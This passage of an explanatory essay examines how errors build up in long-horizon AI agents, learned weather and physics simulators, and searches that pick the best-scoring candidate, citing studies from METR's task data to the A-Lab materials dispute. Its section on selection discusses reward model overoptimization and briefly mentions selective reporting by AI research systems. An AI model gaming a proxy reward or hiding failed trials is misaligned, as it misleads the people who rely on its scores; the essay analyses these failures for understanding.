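Errors cluster in the same way in realistic tasks. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and annotators marked where each run first went wrong. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If errors were independent, the two rates in each field would be equal. The data are observational, so part of the gap may exist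 because difficult stretches of a task produce several errors in a row.

The annotators judged each step on the evidence the agent had at the time, so a sensible step based on an earlier mistake counted as correct. This helps explain why 84.1% of the failed runs in software engineering and computer use ended on a step they had marked correct. Someone who read only that last step would find nothing wrong.

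Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, measured how long mistakes took to have a visible effect. In 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, the original mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the typical gap between the mistake and its visible effect was two thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure, but in 88% of these cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs. Because the sample contained only failures, the figures don't measure how often agents used such evidence to rescue a run.

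### Whether the risk rises or falls during a task

If each error makes later ones more likely, the risk of failure should rise as a task goes on. The largest dataset on this comes from METR, which tests agents on tasks that take people from seconds to many hours. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need for the task fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. This is the chain-of-steps model with minutes in place of steps. Under this model, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

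If an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, the tasks it can do 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it can do half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. Success therefore declines more gradually with task length than a constant risk implies. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant-risk hypothesis because a more flexible curve showed a declining risk for every AI model.

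However, the curve can fall even when later steps are no safer. Suppose an agent's risk of failure is constant within every task, but is 10% per hour in half of the tasks and 50% per hour in the other half. It completes 70% of the one-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally risky, it would complete 0.7², or 49%, of the two-hour tasks. It actually completes 53%, the average of 0.9² and 0.5². The second hour looks safer only because most of the tasks without a failure in the first hour are easy ones.

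In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that curves like METR's cannot rule out a risk of failure that rises within each task, and proposes a test that uses repeated runs. If the risk is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because both involve two hours of exposure to the risk. The single long success is more likely than the two short ones if the risk falls during a task, and less likely if it rises.

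The test found no statistically clear fall in risk for any model in METR's data. In one of METR's two data releases, risk rose for all five of the most capable models. In the other, it rose for three of five in the most careful comparison, but for none of ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. Even a clear rise could have another cause, since longer tasks may be harder per minute. To distinguish this from compounding errors, researchers would need to test agents on the same task cut off at different lengths. For now, we can't tell from the data whether errors compound or whether agents become safer as they go.

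### Steps that shrink errors

Some methods correct earlier mistakes automatically. One way to find the square root of 2 is to guess a value *x* and repeatedly replace it with the average of *x* and 2/*x*. If the first guess is 1.5, the next value should be 1.4167. If a slip gives 1.6 instead, the next two rounds give 1.425 and 1.41425, which is very close to the true value of 1.41421. The error shrinks because every round uses the original number, 2, as well as the previous result. The compression step in T2 also reduced disagreement, but through redundancy in the data.

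Agents can do something similar when they see from their surroundings what went wrong. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors, such as typing into the wrong field. Without help, agents repaired 54.8% of the errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, typically in two or three steps. On the same desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8%. In the simple chain model, repairing 55% of errors would cut the chance of failure over 50 steps from 64% to 36%.

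That calculation is too optimistic if the remaining errors are silent. Partial repair also helped little. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, but only 18.0% when they repaired some, about the same as when they repaired none. Rahman and colleagues found that agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, counting a recovery only if the agent went on to solve the task.

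Whether an agent recovered depended mainly on feedback. In software engineering, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed the mistakes they had missed. In computer use, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. In scientific data analysis, they tended neither to notice their mistakes nor to fix them, although this part of the study had only 102 runs. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) also reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by rechecking it without outside information, and sometimes make it worse.

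Hiding a model's past mistakes can stop it from imitating them. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) had models solve a puzzle in which two rows of pieces must swap places. Each move used a fresh call that showed the model only the current position. This generally worked better than showing the model its history, but later calls could not detect that an earlier move had been wrong. The errors were also concentrated on a few hard moves, which some models got wrong more than half the time. A chain of 100 steps with an average error rate of 1% succeeds 37% of the time if the risk is spread evenly, but never if the same step always fails. Voting among repeated attempts did not help on the hard moves, because the model kept choosing the same wrong answer. Letting the model work out the next eight moves before committing to one allowed it to detect contradictions, and raised the success rate of OpenAI's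 o4-mini from 0 to 76% with 13 pieces on each side.

A research pipeline can also include checks between its stages. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that designs psychology experiments, recruits participants online, analyses the data and writes the paper. To see what the system's reviewer agents contributed, the researchers removed them from one stage at a time and ran the system three times in each condition. One of the three runs failed completely when the methods, the analysis or the writing had no reviewers, though three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate. In the runs that finished without a reviewer for the analysis, the system used much smaller samples and ran separate regressions where a single nested model would have been appropriate. Such weaknesses don't stop the pipeline as a complete failure does, so they pass to the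 next stage and end up in the finished paper.

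## Surrogate models of physical simulations

Surrogates of physical simulations are useful for measuring how errors grow, because researchers can compare each of the surrogate's steps with the slow calculation it replaces. Most of these simulations solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as temperature, pressure or velocity change over space and time. A standard solver divides space into small cells, calculates how fast each quantity is changing in every cell, moves forward by a short time step and repeats. Smaller cells and shorter steps give a more accurate answer but take longer.

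A learned simulator uses a neural network to compute each time step. Researchers run the standard solver and train the network to predict each state in its output from the previous one. To simulate a longer period, they give the network a starting state and repeatedly feed its prediction back in as the next input. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, predicts the world's weather six hours ahead, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 passes through the network.

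### Why a small one-step error can grow

*Autoregression-Free Neural Operators for Time-Dependent PDEs* (2026) explains that a simulator's error after each step combines the network's new error (*d* in the bound on numerical errors) with the error inherited from earlier steps, which the network multiplies by up to *L*. A one-step test measures only the new error because every input comes from the solver and is correct.

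In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, some amplification is unavoidable. Nearly identical states of the real weather drift apart, so an accurate simulator has to make them drift apart too. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) gives the lower limit *L* ≥ e^(λΔ*t*), where Δ*t* is the length of the time step and λ is the rate at which nearby states of the real system separate. If small differences in the weather double every two days, each six-hour step multiplies them by about 1.09, and over 15 days they grow about 180-fold, however small the network's one-step error is.

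Other error amplification is avoidable but harder to notice. As a run continues, the simulator's inputs move away from the states in its training data, a problem that *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability* (2026) discusses. If one quantity, such as the flow through a sealed wall, is exactly zero in every training example, training does not limit what the network does with any other value. Suppose the network multiplies the value by 1.5 and adds 0.001. Its error on every correct input is only 0.001, but when it runs on its own output, the flow through the wall reaches 0.11 after 10 steps and 6.6 after 20. A larger held-out test would not reveal the fault, because the flow would be zero in all of its inputs too.

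Many surrogate runs stay accurate for a while. *Fast Surrogate Modeling of Excitable and Oscillatory FitzHugh-Nagumo Dynamics* (2026) describes a learned simulator of the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, a simplified model of how nerve cells fire that links a fast quantity, the activator, to a slow one, the inhibitor. The simulator was a Fourier neural operator, a common type of network for such problems. It learned steps of 0.01 time units and then ran for 50 steps on its own output, after which the error was about 0.5% for the activator and 0.7% for the inhibitor. The activator's error grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The inhibitor's error fell at first because the inhibitor relaxes slowly, which smoothed out a slight distortion that the network had introduced. But 50 steps cover only half a time unit. If the activator's error kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about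 10% after 1,000 steps.

Comparing two simulators only at the first step can also understate how much they differ later in a run. *Geometry-aware Incremental Neural Operator for Long-Horizon PDE prediction* (2026) compares several networks at five points along each run, on six sets of equations. The best network's lead widened as the runs went on, and several of the other networks diverged on a chaotic system.

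### Ways to slow the drift

The most direct remedy is to train on runs instead of single steps. The network predicts several steps in a row from its own output, and training penalises errors along the whole run, so the network also learns from slightly wrong inputs. Alet and colleagues trained the hurricane model on runs of up to three days, or 12 steps. In experiments in *Small Models, Strong Priors*, this kind of training made single steps less accurate and long runs more accurate. Choosing between the two versions by one-step error would therefore have selected the one that was less accurate over long runs.

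Researchers can also try to reduce error amplification directly. *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling* (2026) trained a network to predict both the solver's output and how much that output changes when the input changes slightly. In a test on turbulent flow, this substantially slowed the growth of errors but did not stop it. *HERO* (2026) kept failed runs from earlier in training and trained the network to outperform them, which lengthened the stable part of runs on nine sets of equations.

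Longer steps give errors fewer chances to build up. The AI weather model Pangu-Weather combines networks that predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead, according to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), so it can forecast seven days ahead in seven 24-hour steps instead of 168 one-hour steps. Another model, FuXi, uses three networks in turn, each tuned for a different five-day part of a 15-day forecast. A network could also predict a whole period at once, but *DiffusionRollout* (2026) reports that feeding the output back in as input has worked better over long periods.

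Training on long runs can introduce a different error. Nobody can predict the exact position of a small storm ten days ahead, and a forecast that puts a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place is penalised twice, once where the storm is missing and once where the forecast wrongly puts it. If training minimises the average squared error, the network therefore scores best by predicting a blurred average of the possible storms, which flattens the extremes. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, think this is a likely reason why FuXi, which was trained on runs of up to 13 days, loses so much fine detail.

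### Weather outside the training record

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the weather falls outside the range of that archive. For each place and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. They then collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. The 2020 data contained 162,751 cases of heat, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind, but many came from the same few weather events because neighbouring places tend to break records together.

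One study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models were generally more accurate over all of 2020, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low for hot records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. These errors hardly affect a yearly average because records are so rare.

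Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect model. Suppose temperatures of 30, 35 and 40 °C are equally likely tomorrow and the record is 38. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 35, which is five degrees too low whenever the record falls. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that underprediction can grow with the margin by which the record is broken for this reason alone, so it does not prove that a model cannot extrapolate. Scoring only the days when a record fell also favours a model that predicts records too often, because its false alarms do not count. Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and added other tests, including one on cases where both forecasts had predicted a record, and HRES still performed better.

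In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of mistake. Their team included the earlier study's first author. They used forecasts made one to ten days ahead for 2022, a year that was not in any of the AI models' training data.

| Model | Heat records missed | False alarms among forecasts of heat records | Wind records missed |
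|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 62% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% |

HRES predicted about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred, while Aurora predicted fewer than half as many. HRES generally scored better when the score covered only records that happened. On longer forecasts, the AI models scored better under a measure that also counts false alarms and penalises them three times as heavily as comparable misses. Which model is better at extremes therefore depends on whether a missed heatwave does more harm than a needless warning. A city planning for heat deaths and a power company scheduling repairs might reasonably choose different models.

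Newer AI models avoid much of the blurring by producing an ensemble, a set of different possible forecasts, instead of one average. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of these models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on records set in 2022. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better on heat records and 34% to 41% better on cold records. Ten days ahead, the gains shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. Three of the four also did better on wind records, but the fourth, a small version of a larger model, was 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble two days ahead.

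A model can improve these scores by avoiding false alarms, which is useful, without getting better at predicting the records that occur. For WeatherNext 2, one of the AI ensembles, about 99% of the two-day improvement on heat came from cases where no record was broken. When heat records were broken, its forecasts were 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's.

The result also depends on which data the forecasts are scored against. When Van Velthoven and colleagues replaced ERA5 with ECMWF's operational analysis, three of the four AI ensembles generally scored worse than the physics-based one on heat records, though most again scored better on records broken by a wide margin. Both datasets are partly model output, so neither provides a conclusive test. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) also scores forecasts against weather station readings. On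 this test, AI ensembles fine-tuned on operational data clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble, even on record heat.

Zhang and colleagues had expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with record events because they learn from the same archive. The later comparisons are evidence against this for temperature but do not settle it for wind. The finding about single forecasts still stands. The AI models tested on 2022 data missed between 65% and 96% of record events, depending on the model and the type of record, and their good overall scores did not reveal these misses.

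### The Dubai storm

An AI weather model can sometimes predict a local record even when its training data for that area contain nothing as extreme. In April 2024, a storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, where the highest value in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, both predicted more than 50 mm. FuXi predicted about 25 mm five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead, which suggests that its earlier forecast was too low more because of blurring over the longer run than because the event was rare.

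Sun and colleagues suspected that GraphCast had learned from similar storms in other parts of the world. To test this, they trained it further on data in which they had capped the rainfall of such storms at 30 mm everywhere except around Dubai. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm. The model still predicted the pattern of winds and pressure correctly, and its worldwide accuracy on 72 test dates hardly changed. Someone who monitored only the global scores would not have noticed that the model could no longer forecast the flood.

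Some of the same researchers had found a similar effect with hurricanes. An AI model trained without storms of category 3 or above could not forecast category 5 storms. When the team removed the strong storms of only one ocean from the training data, the model could still forecast them there, presumably because it had learned from the other oceans.

GraphCast also had trouble with storms inside its training range. For the five wettest comparable storms of 2020–2023, it predicted peaks of 30 to 60 mm five days ahead, but at least 90 mm fell. Its training data included a storm of this type with 126 mm. A simple range check would therefore have wrongly flagged Dubai's rain, which GraphCast forecast well even though it was outside the local range, and wrongly passed these storms, which it forecast badly even though they were inside the worldwide range.

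### Forces between atoms

Machine-learned potentials, like the one that DREAMS used for molecular dynamics, also receive inputs that depend on their earlier predictions. The potential predicts the forces on the atoms, the simulation moves the atoms forward by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), and the potential predicts the forces again. Simulating one nanosecond takes about a million of these steps. A small error in the predicted forces can push the atoms into an arrangement unlike any in the training data, where the next prediction may be less accurate.

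A single chemical bond shows how large the errors can become. The Morse potential, a standard formula, gives the energy needed to stretch a bond by *x* as *D*(1 − e^(−*ax*))². If *D* is 4.5 eV and *a* is 2 per ångström, close to the values for a hydrogen molecule, the curve near *x* = 0 is almost the parabola 18*x*². For vibrations of up to 0.05 ångströms in either direction, the parabola is wrong by less than 5 meV. At a stretch of 1.5 ångströms, it gives 40.5 eV instead of 4.1 eV, and a bond simulated with it could never break.

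A common check on a simulation that uses a surrogate model is whether its total energy stays constant. This check tests whether the forces are consistent with the surrogate's energy formula, so a simulation with consistent forces would pass even if the formula were wrong.

The stability check by Pires and colleagues' agent is therefore good evidence that the agent's potential can rank similar crystals, but much weaker evidence that it is accurate when atoms are squeezed together or pulled apart, as they are during a reaction or in the narrow openings of SOYZOY. Researchers can check a simulation of such events by recalculating some of its atomic arrangements with DFT, but this uses up some of the time the surrogate saved.

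### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

A surrogate can be as accurate as its developers report and still be a poor choice because a standard solver would have been faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) set two rules for comparing surrogates fairly with standard solvers and examined how often researchers had followed them.

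The first rule is to compare the surrogate and the solver on speed at equal accuracy, or on accuracy at equal running time. Developers usually generate training data by running the solver on a very fine grid, and the surrogate trained on that data is less accurate than the solver. But the solver can also run faster at lower accuracy if it uses a coarser grid. In a two-dimensional simulation, doubling the width of the cells leaves a quarter as many and typically allows time steps twice as long, so the solver runs about eight times faster. Comparing the surrogate only with the fine-grid solver can therefore credit the surrogate with a speedup that the solver could achieve by using a coarser grid.

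The second rule is to compare the surrogate with an efficient solver for the same problem. Standard methods differ in speed by orders of magnitude, and picking a good one takes expertise. For example, one article compared its surrogate on a one-dimensional problem with code written for two dimensions.

McGreivy and Hakim searched for every article available by April 2023 that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluids and compared its speed with that of a standard solver. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard solver, four reported doing worse and two had mixed results. Among the 76, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule for fair comparison, two were doubtful and 14 were fair. McGreivy and Hakim usually gave an article the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure whether it had followed a rule. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains, so the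 largest reported speed-ups tended to be the least reliable.

The reviewers then repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline. In nine cases, the new baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original, and in seven it beat the machine-learning solver. A 24-fold advantage reported by Lu and colleagues became a 10-fold disadvantage, and an 80-fold advantage reported by Kochkov and colleagues became a slight loss. Machine learning kept a smaller lead in the other three. The Fourier neural operator of Li and colleagues, for instance, was 7 times faster than the stronger baseline, compared with 1,000 times faster than the original. The ten articles were mostly highly cited and about simple shapes in one or two dimensions, so the seven-in-ten share may not hold for the rest.

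Even a fair comparison of speed leaves out the time it takes to make the surrogate. If generating the data and training the network take as long as 10,000 runs of the solver, the surrogate saves no time until it has replaced more than 10,000 solver runs.

Abstracts also rarely reported negative results. In a random sample of articles in the field, McGreivy and Hakim found 232 whose abstracts mentioned a positive or negative result. Of these, 220 reported only positive results, 12 reported both, and none reported only negative ones. Three articles in the main review compared their method with a weaker solver in the abstract than in the body.

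As a further test, the reviewers examined articles about physics-informed neural networks, which learn by trying to satisfy the equations directly and which specialists know are slower than standard solvers at this task. Only 7 of the 60 articles compared speeds anywhere, which suggests that researchers seldom mention speed when they expect their method to be slower. Five of the 60 (8%) compared speeds in the abstract, against 61 of the 76 articles that claimed a win (80%). This contrast is weaker evidence, because an article had to compare speeds somewhere to be among the 76. Of the 7 articles that compared speeds, 5 did so in the abstract, which is close to the rate in the other group. McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that they have evidence of reporting bias and not proof.

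A research agent that chose its methods based on published speed-ups would inherit these errors, and testing the surrogate's accuracy would not expose them. The 79% figure covers one field up to early 2023, so it should not be read as a rate for surrogates today. The review also left out weather models, which later work has compared with stronger baselines. Alet and colleagues compared the hurricane model with the best available alternative on each measure, and corrected a known bias in an older AI model's wind speeds before including it. Even with the same strong baseline, studies can reach different conclusions if they use different scores, as the dispute over record-breaking weather shows.

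### Hurricane forecasts

Earlier AI weather models predicted the paths of hurricanes well but underestimated their winds. The error came from the models' global training data, whose grid cells, about 28 km wide, are too coarse to capture a hurricane's strongest winds. DeepMind trained its model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms as well as on the global data.

The developers finalised the model's design using storms from 2022, then tested it on later years, training only on data from before each test year. Its five-day forecasts of storm position for 2023 and 2024 were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. Its three-day wind speed forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, a specialised American hurricane model. Alet and colleagues equate that gain with about ten years of progress in conventional forecasting.

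The model's forecasts have also been public since June 2025. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports results for the 2026 season up to 6 September, calculated by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. The model's five-day track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the center's official ones. Its wind speed forecasts were only about as accurate as the center's, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases predicted wind speed better than both. Franklin also co-authored Alet and colleagues' paper, but others can check his figures because the forecasts are public.

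In October, the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana (Meszaros 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Success with one storm is weaker evidence than average accuracy over a season. A month earlier, the model's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell jumped around at first but were still the most accurate overall.

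In live forecasting in 2025, ECMWF's AI model predicted storm tracks well but wind speed so badly that a simple average of past storms would have been better. Its developers introduced a correction in August 2026, which cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms. According to Lowry, the correction does not yet cover the ensemble, which forecasters rely on more.

Quick feedback prevents several of the errors that weakened the fluid studies. Data from a future storm cannot leak into training. Forecasters publish their predictions before they know the outcome, so they can't leave out the bad ones afterwards. The official forecast is a strong baseline, and the people who maintain it have no reason to weaken it. Each forecast covers several days, so within a week developers can see how its errors grow and whether they are in the storm's track or its wind speed.

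Rare events provide much less feedback. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' data for 2022, only 28 readings exceeded a heat record by the widest margin they tested, and some of these probably came from the same heatwave. Long simulations provide almost no feedback before their results are needed. Sun and colleagues note that researchers are now building climate simulators on the same kind of model. A 15-day forecast takes 60 six-hour steps, while a century-long simulation takes about 146,000.

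## How searching for the best result favours errors

Error figures for a surrogate are usually averages over many cases. Researchers who use one to pick the best of many candidates need to know its error on the candidate it ranks first. That error is usually larger than average, and it usually makes the candidate look better than it is. Each score is the candidate's true quality plus an error, so a candidate can rank first because it is good, because its error is favourable, or both.

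### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They studied decisions in which analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They showed that even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, picking the highest introduces a bias, so the chosen option turns out worse on average than its estimate.

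In a simple example quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it overestimates the option's value by 0.85 on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes that with 30 options the average overestimate rises to about 2.

The disappointment shrinks when one option really is better than the rest, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) said that a mistake in their simulation had made the disappointment look too small. For options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, they had reported 0.22 instead of 0.54. The error was silent because the wrong numbers still fell smoothly as the gap widened, as the theory predicts. A consultant, Tim Nieman, spotted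 the problem.

### The best of 150 candidates

Suppose 150 candidates have true qualities that average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and a test adds random error with the same standard deviation. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1. The best of 150 normally distributed scores is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. That is about 37 points here, so the winner scores about 87.

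Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average they also contribute equally to the winner's lead. Its expected true quality is therefore only about 69. The same reasoning applies to a research agent that tries about 150 alignment methods and reports the best. In general, if *q* is the standard deviation of true quality and *e* that of the error, the share of the lead that is real is

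*q*² / (*q*² + *e*²).

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average by this factor before comparing the options. When some measurements are noisier than others, shrinking can change the ranking. Suppose one of the candidates scores 85 on a test with an error of 20, and another scores 75 on a test with an error of 5. The first has an expected quality of 50 + 35 × 100/500 = 57, and the second 50 + 25 × 100/125 = 70.

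A surrogate is like the noisier test when its inputs are unlike its training data. Even if such inputs are rare and hardly affect the average error, they can take many of the top places in the ranking. The correction requires an estimate of *e*, and researchers seldom have a good one for unfamiliar candidates.

Data leakage comes from a flawed test and can inflate the score of a single candidate, whereas the optimizer's curse can arise even when the test is sound. The two overlap when researchers use the same test data to choose the winner and to report its accuracy. Cheating is deliberate, as when someone runs 150 trials and presents the winner as the only one. Such selective reporting, which auditors have looked for in AI research systems, doesn't change the winning score, but it hides the number of trials, which readers need to discount that score. In the earlier example, the winner's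 score was nearly 20 points too high even though nobody hid anything.

### Measuring again and selecting again

Repeated measurement reduces the overestimate. If researchers test every candidate four times and average the results, the standard deviation of the error halves from 10 to 5, and error makes up a fifth of the winner's lead instead of half. With nine tests each, it makes up a tenth. Retesting only the winner and reporting the new score alone takes fewer tests. That score will average 69, because the error in the retest did not affect which candidate was chosen.

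This works only if the second measurement's error is independent of the first. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, and an agent tries changes that make the model no better but alter which questions it gets right. The score then varies with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the attempts are independent, the best score will be about 2 points above 80% after 10 attempts, 3 after 100 and 4 after 1,000. Real variants of one model share most of their answers, so the effect is usually smaller. Running the winner again on the same 1,000 questions would not expose the inflated score, because the inflation comes from which questions are in the test.

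Some research agents work this way. An engineer writing for O'Reilly describes a set-up based on autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The agent edits a training script, trains a model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model does better on validation data. Otherwise it restores the old version and tries something else. Karpathy's run produced 20 improvements from 700 experiments in two days. The engineer's agent ran 40 experiments overnight, kept nine changes and lowered the validation loss, a measure of error, by 5.9%. The agent chose the nine changes using the same data that was used to measure the gain, so 5.9% is probably somewhat too high. The bias may be slight if the validation set is large, and a single test on new data would measure it.

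### Errors that repetition cannot remove

The engineer's run also had a fault that repeating the experiments would not have averaged out. A code-checking tool on the rented computer changed one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 whenever the agent saved the script. From some point on, every experiment used a setting that the agent had not chosen. Nothing crashed, and the results were plausible. The engineer found the cause only after the scores had stopped improving, and lost about four hours of computing.

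A fault in the test itself is worse, because a search can find it. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 in the example above is average but triggers a bug that gives it the top score. The bug barely changes the test's average error. The table shows what happens as the search includes more candidates.

| Candidates tested | Chance that at least one triggers the bug | Expected true quality of the winner |
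|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1% | 62 |
| 150 | 14% | 66 |
| 1,500 | 78% | 55 |
| 15,000 | almost 100% | 50 |

As the search grows, the winner's true quality improves at first and then declines, while its score keeps rising. If the errors had been random like those in the first example, the winner's true quality would have kept improving, but more slowly than its score.

Language models provided an early example of this rise and fall. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model to score well on the reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues found that people liked a model's summaries more after some of this optimisation, but less as it went further, even though the reward model's scores continued to rise.

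Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more precisely. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. In one method, the language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The gain in gold score followed the curve

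*d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved from the language model's ordinary answers, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back to zero at twice that distance. For this method *d* grows slowly, from 1.9 at 100 answers to 2.9 at 10,000. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. Since the gold model was itself a stand-in for people, the curve describes how one model's judgement departs from another's, but its shape agrees with the earlier result from human judges.

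Later work reduced the problem without removing it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) trained several reward models and penalised answers on which the models' scores differed. In a similar artificial set-up, this almost eliminated the decline when picking the best of *n* answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) also found that using several reward models helped, but some faults remained because all the models shared them.

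### Predicted materials and the A-Lab dispute

In materials science, the score is often a compound's calculated stability. A compound is stable if no combination of competing compounds has a lower energy. In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME project had predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals. Chemists have made only several hundred of the millions of structures that AI had identified as stable, according to *From prediction to realization*.

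A-Lab, the robotic laboratory in Berkeley, was meant to close this gap. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes its attempt to make 58 target materials that calculations predicted to be stable or within 10 meV per atom of stability. Language models trained on published recipes proposed the ingredients. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured how the products scattered X-rays, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software used this pattern to infer what each sample contained, and recorded a success if the target made up more than half of it. Otherwise, the laboratory tried another recipe until it had none left. In 17 days it tried 355 recipes and recorded success for 41 targets. Two more successes followed after people reground or reheated the samples.

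Some of the targets were on the list because of errors in the calculations, which the failed syntheses exposed. DFT puts LaMnO₃, a compound that chemists have often made, 120 meV per atom above the limit of stability. This removed a strong competitor and made La₅Mn₅O₁₆ look stable, but every attempt to make it produced LaMnO₃ instead. A poor setting in the calculation for Yb₂O₃, another known oxide, probably made YbMoO₄ look stable in the same way, and A-Lab also failed to make it.

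A-Lab's way of counting successes could also favour errors, because it kept trying recipes for each target until the software reported a success. It used about six recipes per target. If the software wrongly reported success for, say, 10% of failed recipes, a target with six failed recipes would have a 47% chance of at least one false success. Any such error rate matters more when a single reported success ends the search.

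In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu, Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues (2024) examined the X-ray results and found fault with the analysis of 35 of the 36 compounds that they counted as full successes. The most common problem, in 24 cases, was that there was no evidence that the atoms were in the predicted order. In 18 cases the proposed structure fitted the measurements very badly. In eight, A-Lab's team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted. Three compounds were already in the standard crystal database. Some compounds had more than one of these faults.

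This last problem arose because the search did not account for compositional disorder, which occurs in many real crystals when two kinds of atom share the same set of positions at random. A-Lab's targets came from a database that contained only perfectly ordered structures. An ordered version of a known disordered compound can therefore look both stable, because a very similar compound exists, and new, because the crystal database lists only the disordered form. A search for stable compounds missing from the crystal database will tend to collect such versions, and a larger search will collect more.

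Five of the 36 were ordered versions of lead-antimony compounds that other chemists had reported in 1985 and 1986. For one of the five, the ordered and disordered forms would give almost identical X-ray patterns, so A-Lab could hardly have distinguished them with its measurement. For another target, Mg₃NiO₄, the ordered form should have produced an extra peak, which was missing.

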